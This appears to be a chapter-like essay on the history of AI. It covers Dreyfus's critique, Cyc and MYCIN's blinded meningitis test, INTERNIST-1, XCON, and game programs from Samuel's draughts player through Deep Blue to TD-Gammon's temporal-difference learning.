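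Dreyfus argued that the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the words, so a program trying to work out either would go round in a circle. Papert replied with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each number depends on the other, but solving the equations together gives x = 100 and y = 1. This is a good answer to the claim that mutual dependence makes a problem unsolvable, but it helps less with ordinary conversation, where nobody has written down how the words and the context depend on each other.

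Papert also thought that Dreyfus held machines to a superhuman standard. Dreyfus had imagined a program that bets on horses and ignores some possible factors, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. He wrote that such a program would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that any human gambler would sometimes do worse than another for the same reason.

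Papert's most important argument was about size. He held that intelligence comes from knowledge and from operations on that knowledge, so a truly intelligent system would have to be large, perhaps larger than one programmer could build. He thought it "almost perverse" to draw general conclusions from the failures of very small experiments. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to their successes. If intelligence requires vast knowledge, a program's success with a few facts about blocks is also little evidence that its method will produce intelligence.

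### Two attempts to write common sense down

Charniak's work on children's stories was an early test of whether researchers could write down enough background knowledge. In one of his stories, Penny and Janet go shopping for presents on Jack's birthday. Janet decides to get a kite, but Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has one and "will make you take it back". Readers know that "it" is the new kite. A program that chose the last kite mentioned would take "it" to mean the kite Jack already owns.

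Charniak's solution used "demons", small routines that a sentence can activate to wait for likely events later in the story. A mention of a birthday activates demons that watch for presents and for the possibility that the child already has the same present. Demons also fill in facts the story leaves out, including the rule that someone who has an object doesn't want another like it.

Dreyfus objected that this rule is false for dollar bills, cookies and marbles. Papert and a colleague, Ira Goldstein, had described such rules as defaults, which a program should follow unless the story indicates otherwise. But a story about marbles wouldn't mention that children like to have more than one, so the programmer would have to list the exceptions, and then the exceptions to those. For example, a child with one cookie might not want another if the first is three feet across, unless the child is unusually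 fond of cookies. Dreyfus concluded that the list could never be finished.

Papert's reply about the horse race weakens that conclusion. People are also bad at anticipating strange cases, and a program that misunderstood a story about a giant cookie might still understand most stories. But Charniak's difficulty was that even ordinary stories needed so much knowledge. According to Dreyfus, the story programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old, and nobody knew how to supply it. Dreyfus was not a neutral judge, but Minsky's confidence had also faded. Minsky had once predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

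Douglas Lenat thought his predecessors simply hadn't tried hard enough. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it, for example that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is also in Washington. Lenat wanted a store of knowledge 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than a typical expert system's. He avoided the microworld approach of starting with concepts suited to one task, because he thought it would bring quick success in a narrow domain and then leave the programmer "painted into a corner". Once Cyc held enough knowledge, it was supposed to learn by reading. In a television programme around 1991, Lenat gave the project a 60 percent chance of success.

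Lenat knew how much background knowledge a short sentence can require. In his example, Mary sees a dog in the window and wants "it", meaning the dog. If she smashes "it" or presses her nose against "it", the word means the window. Dreyfus thought that readers understand such sentences by imagining themselves in Mary's place, using their own feelings and their experience of having a body. Lenat's answer was to describe emotion, perception and movement in enough detail for a program to reason about them.

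Lenat acknowledged a problem that involves both explanations for the failure of microworlds. As programmers add assertions, a program has more to search through, and the slowdown is often explosive. His remedy was to add knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus objected that the program would have to search these additions too, which might make the problem worse. People, he argued, usually find it easier to recall something relevant the more they know about a situation. On this view, combinatorial explosion occurs partly because the program has no sense of what matters.

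Cyc eventually grew far larger than anything the microworld researchers had built. By 2017 it held roughly 24.5 million rules and assertions, which had taken well over 1,000 person-years to write. That was more than Minsky's early estimates of how many facts common sense would require. Dreyfus and his brother reported his estimate as a few hundred thousand, and Dreyfus later reported it as 10 million. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never became the system Lenat had hoped for, which would learn freely by reading instead of relying on people to enter most of its knowledge.

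Cyc's staff were still adding to the list after more than thirty years, which counts against Minsky and Papert's prediction that it would level off. This doesn't prove that the list is endless, because a defender of the prediction can always argue that 24.5 million assertions were too few, or that Lenat's team chose the wrong way to organise them.

### Winograd's change of mind

Winograd came to agree with much of this criticism. He wrote that the AI programs of the late 1960s and early 1970s were too literal because they treated words as bricks for building a meaning. He thought words in real conversation are more like sketches and hints, and the listener has to supply the rest. He called the programs "brittle" and noted that they coped poorly with the fragments and unnoticed metaphors of natural speech.

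Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that by the late 1980s Winograd had "lost faith" in AI and was teaching the philosopher Martin Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. He had come to think that the main difficulty was the common-sense background that determines which goals and strategies are relevant. His testimony is valuable because he had built the most admired microworld program. But it isn't independent support for Hubert Dreyfus, who had based much of his argument on Heidegger.

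In *Thinking machines*, Winograd wrote that he now saw more truth in the critics' objections than in his colleagues' enthusiastic predictions. He blamed a philosophy he called "patchwork rationalism", rather than computer hardware or logic, and compared the kind of intelligence it could produce to a bureaucracy. An office can process thousands of forms correctly without any clerk understanding the applicants' lives, but it has trouble with an applicant whose situation doesn't fit the form. Similarly, SHRDLU dealt well with requests that fitted its categories but had no other knowledge to draw on when a request didn't fit.

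### What language models add

Language models have since done much of what the microworld researchers wanted. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model. Nobody writes rules about kites or returning presents, yet current models can explain which kite Jack will make Janet take back and what Mary smashed, and they can answer similar questions about newly invented stories. They can also talk about blocks, as Hesse's rerun of the SHRDLU conversation showed.

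This success counts against the idea that combinatorial explosion rules out conversation on a wide range of subjects. A language model doesn't search a list of facts, and choosing the next word takes it about as much calculation for contract law as for kites. Lighthill's warning was about extending Winograd's methods, and it remains sound for programs that search through explicit statements. He also reported a general view that researchers were unlikely, before the end of the twentieth century, to develop a broad system that learned from a large store of knowledge, and they didn't. Even for a language model, explosion is still a problem when a task requires a long series of choices that depend on one another.

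Language models are a mixed result for Dreyfus. They learn from text in which birthdays, money, friendship and disappointment are already connected, and they handle the blocks table as one small topic among many. This reverses Minsky and Papert's plan and fits Dreyfus's view that small worlds depend on a larger shared one. By 1992 he also considered neural networks, the family of learning systems that includes language models, more promising than written rules, but he still wondered whether the networks' early successes would generalise.

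But Dreyfus also thought that common sense depended on having a body and feelings. Defenders of Cyc had cited Madeleine, who was blind from birth and couldn't use her hands to read braille, but had acquired common sense from books people read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a body, emotions and a lifetime of dealing with people. Language models have none of these, yet they handle Lenat's sentences about Mary and the window. Dreyfus could reply that people with bodies wrote the text, or that a correct answer isn't the same as understanding. Neither reply justifies his 1960s claim that digital computers could not produce intelligent behaviour.

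Papert's argument about size looks better than it did when Cyc was its main test, because enormous language models have succeeded by drawing on far more material than Lenat's staff could ever have typed in. But these models also learn without explicit rules, so their success can't show how much of Cyc's trouble came from writing knowledge down as rules and how much came from having too little of it. A direct comparison would need a far larger collection of handwritten rules. At Cyc's pace of about 25,000 assertions per person-year, writing a billion would take 40,000 person-years.

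## How expert systems matched specialists and where they failed

Building an expert system is a much smaller job than writing down what everybody knows, as Lenat's team tried to do. The builders write down only what specialists know about one subject and leave common sense to the program's users. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. It had about 450 rules and 1,000 other facts, a tiny fraction of what Cyc eventually held. In a careful test published in 1979, outside judges rated MYCIN's prescriptions slightly higher than those of Stanford's specialists.

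According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, the Stanford group first wanted a program that would monitor antibiotic prescriptions and warn doctors about inappropriate ones. They soon realised that a program couldn't recognise a bad choice of drugs without expertise in choosing them. The monitoring program would also have had to collect data from three separate computers. Asking doctors to type in the data postponed that problem, so MYCIN became a consultation program that doctors could use at a terminal.

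### How MYCIN chose its questions

MYCIN stored most of its medical knowledge as if-then rules. In each rule, evidence for certain facts counted as evidence for a further fact. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, selected which rules to apply. Specialists could read and criticise the rules, and the builders could add a new one without rewriting the program.

The engine mostly worked backwards, from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. Here is a simplified illustration, using a clue that mattered in one of the 1979 test cases:

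```
Rule 1: IF   the patient has meningitis
        AND  the illness came on slowly
        THEN there is evidence for tuberculosis

Rule 2: IF   the headaches began at least a week before admission
        THEN the illness came on slowly
```

To find out whether tuberculosis might be the cause, the engine looks for rules with that conclusion and finds Rule 1. It then has to check whether the illness came on slowly, which leads it to Rule 2. No rule can determine when the headaches began, so MYCIN asks the doctor. If the doctor types "WHY" instead of answering, MYCIN displays Rule 2, and a second "WHY" brings up Rule 1. SHRDLU explained its actions in much the same way, by going back up a chain of goals.

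MYCIN avoided combinatorial explosion because it chose its answers from a fixed list of 120 organisms. Doctors often have to treat a patient for several possible organisms at once, and there are more than three billion ways to choose six from 120. MYCIN avoided searching through these combinations by gathering evidence about each organism separately and then prescribing for the ones with enough support. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the final chapter of the 1984 book, points out that the program could have reached the same diagnoses by going down the list one organism at a time, though the consultation would have been unpleasant.

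### Adding up uncertain evidence

Few medical rules hold in every case, so the specialists gave each rule a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that represents how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion or counts against it. A factor of 0.6 means, roughly, that the evidence removes 60% of the remaining doubt, not that the patient has a 60% chance of having the disease. If the disease had a 20% probability beforehand, the doubt was 80%, and removing 60% of it raises the probability to 68%.

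When two rules support the same conclusion, with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combines them like this:

```
combined factor = x + y(1 - x)
```

Suppose the factors are 0.6 and 0.5. The first leaves a doubt of 0.4, and the second removes half of that, so the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order makes no difference, and the combined factor can never go above 1.

The formula assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once a doctor knows whether the patient has the disease, learning about one piece doesn't change how likely the other is. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman (1992) uses news reports about the Chernobyl nuclear disaster to show what happens when this assumption is false. Someone who learns from the radio, television and a newspaper that thousands of people have died has good reason to believe it, but much less reason if all three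 reports came from the same source. If each report has a factor of 0.5, the formula gives a combined factor of 0.875 in both cases, even though the right answer is 0.5 when there is only one original report.

Medical evidence often overlaps. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is. MYCIN's builders included overlapping rules so that the program could still reach a good conclusion when a test result was missing. But when all the results were available, MYCIN could count the same evidence more than once. The builders dealt with this by hand, combining related evidence into a single rule where possible and otherwise adjusting the certainty factors.

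This kind of correction is manageable with a small set of rules. Ten rules that support the same conclusion form 45 pairs to check for overlap, but a hundred form 4,950. Weak evidence also accumulates. Twenty-one rules with a factor of only 0.2 each combine to 0.99, which is close to certainty. *Major Lessons from This Work* warns that the method depends on only a few rules applying at any point, because otherwise every hypothesis ends up at 0.99 and the program can't tell strong hypotheses from weak ones.

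Adams (1976) found another flaw in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. Suppose some evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90% and the probability of another from 20% to 80%. The first disease gets a certainty factor of 0.5, because the evidence removed half of the doubt, and the second gets 0.75. A program that ranks diseases by these factors puts the second disease first, even though it is less likely.

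Adams thought MYCIN probably succeeded despite such problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and he expected the same scheme to do worse in many other fields. The choice of treatment also left room for error, because MYCIN prescribed for a group of likely organisms and didn't have to rank them precisely. The builders found that specialists never needed more than four or five different strengths of evidence.

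### The blinded test

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN's advice on blood infections was encouraging but hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) removed that source of bias in a test on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*.

A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods or its rules about meningitis chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The physician had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the start of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries without changing the program. They gave the same summaries to five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the same field, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. All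 eight could consult any books and take as long as they needed. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had actually received.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, judged the prescriptions. The judges received the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. For each case, each judge wrote his own recommendation and then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

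| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases in which most judges approved | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
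| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the safer conclusion is that it matched the specialists rather than beat them. The judges often disagreed with one another, so its 65% score doesn't mean that a third of its prescriptions were mistakes. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin. The other four judges wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable.

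The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but they used more drugs than MYCIN did. They prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's performance partly to its detailed, up-to-date knowledge of meningitis and partly to its thoroughness, since it always considered the rare diseases on its list.

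The test of MYCIN is much better evidence than Winograd's demonstration of SHRDLU, in which the programmer wrote the questions himself. An outsider chose MYCIN's cases, and independent experts judged its answers without knowing where they came from. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the test was small but reported that several hundred other cases had confirmed MYCIN's competence.

However, the physician who chose the test cases included only patients with infectious meningitis, so MYCIN never had to recognise that a patient had some other kind of illness. People had also examined the patients, ordered the first tests and decided which findings belonged in the summaries. The test showed how well MYCIN could choose drugs after people had selected and summarised suitable cases. Yu and colleagues noted that it did not settle whether doctors would accept the program, whether it would help their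 patients, what it would cost or what legal problems it might raise.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The builders of MYCIN intended to try it on hospital wards but never did. By 1978, before the results of the blinded test were in print, they had stopped work on its knowledge of infectious diseases. In explaining why, *Major Lessons from This Work* says the group was, in retrospect, "naive" to assume that doctors would adopt a program if it performed well on a problem that doctors often got wrong.

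A consultation with MYCIN usually involved typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the number grew as the builders added rules. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building, but the builders had never connected them to MYCIN. Doctors couldn't enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it. Most of them would rather phone a specialist. MYCIN also needed an expensive computer, which was hard to justify for a program that covered only a couple of kinds of infection.

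The builders worked at a teaching hospital, where doctors needed the program less, or at least didn't want it. They had little contact with the doctors most likely to benefit, who worked elsewhere. Health agencies wanted a finished product, and after an initial three-year grant from the National Institutes of Health, the group could get money only for AI research. Their medical collaborators were also moving on to other things.

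Hardly any of these reasons concern the quality of MYCIN's prescriptions. MYCIN was not unusual among medical programs. As late as 1987, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that few programs, if any, had an active role in advising physicians.

### A patient with cholera

John McCarthy, who had earlier defended AI against Lighthill, was impressed by MYCIN's results but thought its lack of common sense made it brittle. *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (1984) gives the example of a doctor telling MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but McCarthy expected the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over.

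Cholera kills by causing severe diarrhoea, which drains the body of fluid, so a doctor has to replace the fluid while the antibiotic takes effect. MYCIN couldn't infer this because its rules led from findings to organisms and from organisms to drugs, and didn't describe how the patient's condition would change. McCarthy pointed out that the program had information about bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none about illness or death. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, he adds that MYCIN made no predictions about the effects of treatment. A doctor couldn't ask it what would happen if the patient took penicillin, or when the patient might be able to go home.

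MYCIN did not predict the effects of treatments, but this did little harm within its own field. The specialists who supplied its rules had already considered those effects, so MYCIN could give good advice without working them out. For cholera, which was outside that field, the rules still produced a drug recommendation, but nobody had checked whether the patient needed anything else.

McCarthy allowed that a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for advice about it. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. He asked experts whether it was appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for use on small computers. Some approved, provided that someone kept it up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable, because it had no way to detect when a case was beyond its limits.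 McCarthy suspected that this objection came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots.

His allowance is reasonable for cholera, a well-known disease with an obvious and urgent symptom. It is less reassuring when the doctor knows less than the program and so most wants its advice. The builders hoped to help doctors who had little experience of particular infections, and those doctors would also have had the most trouble spotting an incomplete answer.

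Some of MYCIN's failures were easy to notice. Scientists identified the bacteria behind Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, so its list of organisms didn't include them. If a doctor typed in an organism that wasn't on the list, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". This didn't help treat the patient, but the doctor knew to look elsewhere. The cholera prescription was more dangerous because it looked just like a good one.

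McCarthy also once told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient, and the program accepted this. The builders had given MYCIN a rule that male patients aren't pregnant, to stop it from asking pointless questions, but the rule evidently didn't make it reject the sample. Charniak had met the same difficulty with children's stories, where each everyday fact he wrote down depended on others he hadn't.

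### Using the method for other subjects

MYCIN's builders had kept the medical rules separate from the inference engine, so they could test whether their method would extend to other subjects. They removed the rules and called what was left EMYCIN. The method extended beyond infections, and people used EMYCIN to build programs for interpreting lung-function tests, diagnosing blood-clotting disorders, giving tax advice and helping engineers analyse structures.

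However, EMYCIN needed a particular kind of problem, and *Major Lessons from This Work* lists the requirements. The possible answers should come from a list made in advance, and the data should describe the situation at a single moment. The subject should be narrow enough to write down in a reasonable time, and the problem should be definable in a "closed world" with a limited vocabulary. EMYCIN was good at diagnosis and classification but poorly suited to planning or to monitoring a patient whose condition keeps changing. Even within MYCIN, the builders had to write special procedures to choose the best combination of drugs. EMYCIN therefore supports the claim that a method will extend to new subjects, but only when someone can first turn those subjects into small, closed worlds.

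### INTERNIST-1 and the whole of internal medicine

Harry Pople, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, and Jack Myers, a prominent physician there, tried to cover a much wider field with INTERNIST-1, a program meant to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine, including several in the same patient. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that about 15 person-years of work had produced descriptions of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 symptoms, test results and other findings.

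INTERNIST-1 gave each possible disease a score. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings it could explain, up to 80 points for a finding that occurs only with that disease. It lost points for expected findings the patient didn't have and for important findings it couldn't explain. The program then compared the leading disease with others that explained the same findings. If the leader was at least 90 points ahead, INTERNIST-1 accepted that diagnosis, set aside the findings it explained and repeated the process for the rest. Otherwise, it usually asked more questions.

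To evaluate INTERNIST-1, Miller and colleagues used difficult cases from 1969 that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published with the pathologists' final diagnoses. They reviewed 42 cases but kept only 19, because each of the other 23 involved at least one major diagnosis that was missing from the program's knowledge. They estimated that the program included 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Even at 75%, the chance that it includes all the diagnoses of a patient who has three is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

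The 19 remaining cases had 43 major diagnoses between them. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the doctors at the patients' hospital got 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal got 35. These totals include tentative diagnoses if the correct disease was the first choice. The program named 11 diseases the patients didn't have, but each group of doctors named 13.

INTERNIST-1 came fairly close to the hospital doctors, which is impressive for such a broad subject. Leaving out the 23 cases was a fair way to test its reasoning, since it couldn't have named a disease it had no description of. But a doctor using it on a real patient wouldn't know in advance whether the program covered the right diagnoses. Miller and colleagues concluded that it wasn't reliable enough for clinical use.

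Many of INTERNIST-1's mistakes came from missing knowledge about causes, time and the body's layout. One patient had low blood potassium and a brain disorder that can result from liver disease. The program attributed the low potassium to the brain disorder, although low potassium can help to bring on that disorder, so it never searched for the real cause of the low potassium. In another case, it couldn't tell whether the pressure on a patient's stomach came from the pancreas or the liver, so it diagnosed a liver tumour instead of an inflamed pancreas.

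INTERNIST-1 also counted overlapping evidence twice. People with high blood levels of one form of bilirubin, a yellow pigment, usually have it in their urine too, but the program gave a disease separate points for each finding. This favoured the most common explanations. MYCIN's builders had corrected such overlaps by hand in a few hundred rules. Doing the same for 3,550 findings would be a far larger job, and Miller and colleagues proposed reorganising the program's knowledge around causes instead.

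Later programs had similar trouble with hard cases. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* tested four of them, including INTERNIST-1's successor QMR, on 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%.

### XCON and the cost of keeping up

The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation had much more practical success with XCON, a program that checked customers' orders. Digital built its VAX computers to order from many different parts, and an order could easily leave out a necessary part or include incompatible ones. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the program, which he called R1. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that R1 worked out what an order needed to be complete and consistent, then drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Digital used it regularly from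 January 1980.

By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*. It saved an estimated $25 million a year. Digital had previously tried and failed to write a conventional program for the same job.

XCON had several advantages over MYCIN. It worked on orders that the company already had to process, so nobody had to start a separate consultation. Its domain was also easier to describe completely. New bacteria can emerge unnoticed, but a computer contains only parts that somebody has designed, and Digital could look up what they were and how they connected.

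But Digital also kept changing that world. XCON had about 750 rules when the company received it in 1980. Soloway and colleagues reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that it had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, so Digital was writing a successor in a new language to make changes easier.

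In principle, programmers can add or change one rule without touching the others. But when there are thousands of rules, they also have to work out which others the change will affect. XCON's success in 1980 therefore couldn't show how much work it would take to keep the program working in 1987.

### What happened to the commercial systems

XCON and other early successes encouraged many companies to build expert systems. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, took an important subset of the commercial systems in a 1987 catalogue, tracked them down by telephone and collected detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, companies abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive.

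Gill found that the most important causes of the systems' short lives seemed to be that users didn't accept them, companies couldn't keep the developers, the change from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities shifted. Poor technical performance and failure to meet economic goals generally weren't the cause, so his data don't support the purely technical explanation that the systems were too brittle for real work. A decade earlier, MYCIN had run into most of the problems Gill identified, even though the judges had approved of its prescriptions.

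These organisational causes are partly connected to the technology. Losing a developer does more damage when a program needs dozens of changes a week and few other people understand its rules. A program that could learn about new products by itself would have been easier to maintain. Gill's sample may also understate technical failure, because a system that had never worked properly was less likely to appear in a catalogue of commercial applications.

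*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is more positive. It found published records of 440 expert systems in use, some of which had cut the time for a task from days to minutes or seconds. But companies are more likely to publish their successes than their failures, and few write a second article when they stop using a system. A program that a company described in 1988 could have been out of use by 1992, so the two surveys don't necessarily conflict.

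## What the rules of a board game do for a program

MYCIN's builders had to turn a small part of medicine into a closed world by hand. A board game is a closed world already. Its rules settle what the pieces are, how they move and how the game ends, and a programmer who copies those rules into a computer gets four things that few real tasks offer:

- An exact simulator, which is a program that computes what happens after each action. A chess program can work out the board after any move without error. A simulator for treating patients would have to predict how their bodies respond.
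- A list of legal moves. The program picks from the list and never has to come up with an option that nobody mentioned.
- A clear result. Every game ends in a win, a loss or sometimes a draw, and nobody has to judge which.
- Unlimited replays. The program can play millions of games, or return to one position and try something else, and no patient or machine comes to harm.

The builders of game programs knew how much the rules helped them. Tesauro (1995) pointed out in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that a program learning to trade might have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from, while a game program can generate unlimited experience.

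### Samuel's draughts program

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned to play draughts, or checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) explains that he chose a game because it removes many of the complications of real-life problems. He wanted a definite goal and definite, known rules, and he noted that many economically important problems lack such rules. Draughts was still hard enough to be interesting. He estimated that exploring every possible path through the game would take about 10²¹ centuries on a computer far faster than his own.

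The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score. The score was a weighted sum:

```
score = piece advantage + w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + ... + w16 × f16
```

Each f is a number that measures one feature of the position, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other, and each w is the weight given to that number.

To choose a move, the program assumed that its opponent would make the best reply. Suppose that after move A the possible replies lead to scores of +8 and −5, and after move B they lead to +3 and +2. The opponent's best reply would leave −5 after A and +2 after B, so the program plays B. This reasoning is safe only because the rules specify every reply the opponent could make.

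Samuel's program learned by comparing its scores at different times. If a position scored poorly at first but better after a move or two and further lookahead, the first score had probably been too low. The program then gave more weight to the features that had favoured the position and less to the others. In self-play, one version, Alpha, kept adjusting its weights while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta got Alpha's weights. After Alpha had failed about three times, the program set its largest adjustable weight to zero to move it away from settings that weren't improving its play.

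Samuel supplied the 38 features himself, and the program selected 16 to use at a time. He also gave piece advantage a positive sign, so having more pieces raised a position's score. If he had reversed that sign, the program would have learned to get better at losing its pieces.

Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of play, to beat its programmer at checkers. He added that the principles were "of course, applicable to many other situations", and he hoped that learning would eventually spare programmers much of their detailed work. But he classed his own program with systems designed to learn one thing, which needed reprogramming for every new use, and he thought general-purpose learning machines were a long way off. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a greatly improved program that still could not outplay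 masters.

He was right about the principle. Correcting an early estimate with a later, better-informed one became a central method of machine learning, although the program itself only ever played draughts.

### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

People expected much more from chess. In 1958 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

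The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. McCarthy thought this was probably in 1966, when computers at Stanford and in Moscow were playing a year-long match by telegraph. Geneticists study fruit flies because a thousand fit in a bottle and a new generation takes a week or two. Chess was similarly convenient because researchers could easily compare a program with a person and had plenty of test positions with known answers. As Ensmenger (2011) puts it in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the idea was that something simple and familiar can produce valid knowledge about more complex systems.

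The British AI researcher Donald Michie compared computer chess with the fly-breeding experiments of the First World War years, which laid the foundations for genetic engineering decades later. He wanted chess research encouraged "in a very intense way".

Fruit flies are informative because their genes work much as other animals' genes do. Chess would be informative in the same way only if the methods that win at chess were also needed for other problems. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, was a test of this.

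Deep Blue used the same method as Samuel's program on a much larger scale. It listed the legal moves, looked ahead, and scored the positions it reached, assuming best play by both sides. It scored positions on thousands of features, and IBM's engineers, with help from grandmasters, set most of the weights by hand. Special chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second.

A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means examining 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. Deep Blue could have done that in nine seconds. Chess programs can also skip most of these positions without changing the answer. In the draughts example, a program that already knows B is worth +2 can drop A as soon as it finds the reply that leaves −5, because the opponent's other replies can't raise A's value. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, this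 shortcut reduces 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000, which leaves time to look much further ahead. The shortcut also depends on the rules, because the program has to know that the opponent can make the damaging reply. A general who finds one bad outcome of a plan usually can't be sure that the enemy is able to bring it about.

None of this work gave Deep Blue an ability outside chess. According to the magazine Distillations, Kasparov recognised that even in chess it couldn't adapt to a new strategy during a game.

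John McCarthy liked Kronrod's comparison enough to give a talk about it, *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), but he thought the field had misused it. Researchers had concentrated on winning tournaments, which he considered more a sport than a science. After the 1997 match he wrote that it was as if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies to race. They would have learned some science, but mainly they would have "very fast fruit flies". A program also needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player to reach the same level, which he thought showed how little anyone understood about intelligence.

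McCarthy's complaint describes the engineering fairly but understates the importance of the result. Before 1997 a reasonable person could believe, with Newell, Shaw and Simon, that championship chess required something close to general intelligence. Deep Blue proved that belief wrong. Developers have continued to make chess programs stronger. The nineteenth major release of Stockfish, a free program far stronger than Deep Blue, gained up to 44 rating points over the eighteenth, enough to score about 56% against it.

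### How TD-Gammon learned from its own predictions

Deep Blue's kind of search is impractical in backgammon. Players roll dice before each move, and with 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, a program would have to consider about 400 possibilities for every turn it looked ahead. A good backgammon program therefore has to judge positions well without looking far ahead.

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, trained a neural network to do this. The network takes in a position and estimates who will win. Its behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers, again called weights, and after each move in a game the program changed them by this rule:

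```
w[t+1] - w[t] = α × (Y[t+1] - Y[t]) × S

S = sum for k = 1 to t of  λ^(t-k) × ∇Y[k]
```

The symbols mean the following:

- `t` counts the positions in the game so far, and `w[t]` stands for all the weights at that point. The left side of the rule is therefore the change in the weights.
- `Y[t]` is the network's estimate for position t. It can be read as White's chance of winning, though the real network had four outputs, for ordinary and double wins by each side.
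- `Y[t+1] - Y[t]` is the temporal difference (the "TD" in TD-Gammon), or how much the estimate changed in one move. If White's chance rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the earlier estimate was probably too low.
- `α` (alpha) is a small constant that keeps each change modest.
- `∇Y[k]`, the gradient, records how much the estimate for position k would change if each weight went up slightly. The weights with the most influence on the estimate change the most.
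- `λ` (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how far back the correction reaches. If it is 0.5, the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it gets half, and the one before that gets a quarter.

At the end of the game, the program replaces `Y[t+1]` with the actual result. This is the only point at which the network learns from anything besides its own estimates. Over many games, the results improve the estimates for the final positions first, then for earlier ones, back to the opening. If the result were unclear or disputed, every earlier estimate would be unreliable too.

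The network chose the moves for both sides, starting with random weights. Its first games were so bad that some lasted thousands of moves, when human games take 50 or 60. But they ended, partly because backgammon pieces only move forward unless an opponent hits them. The dice also helped by pushing the games into many different positions. Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, a program that trains against itself might explore only a narrow range of positions. It could then develop "some horrible strategy" that looked fine because its only opponent shared it.

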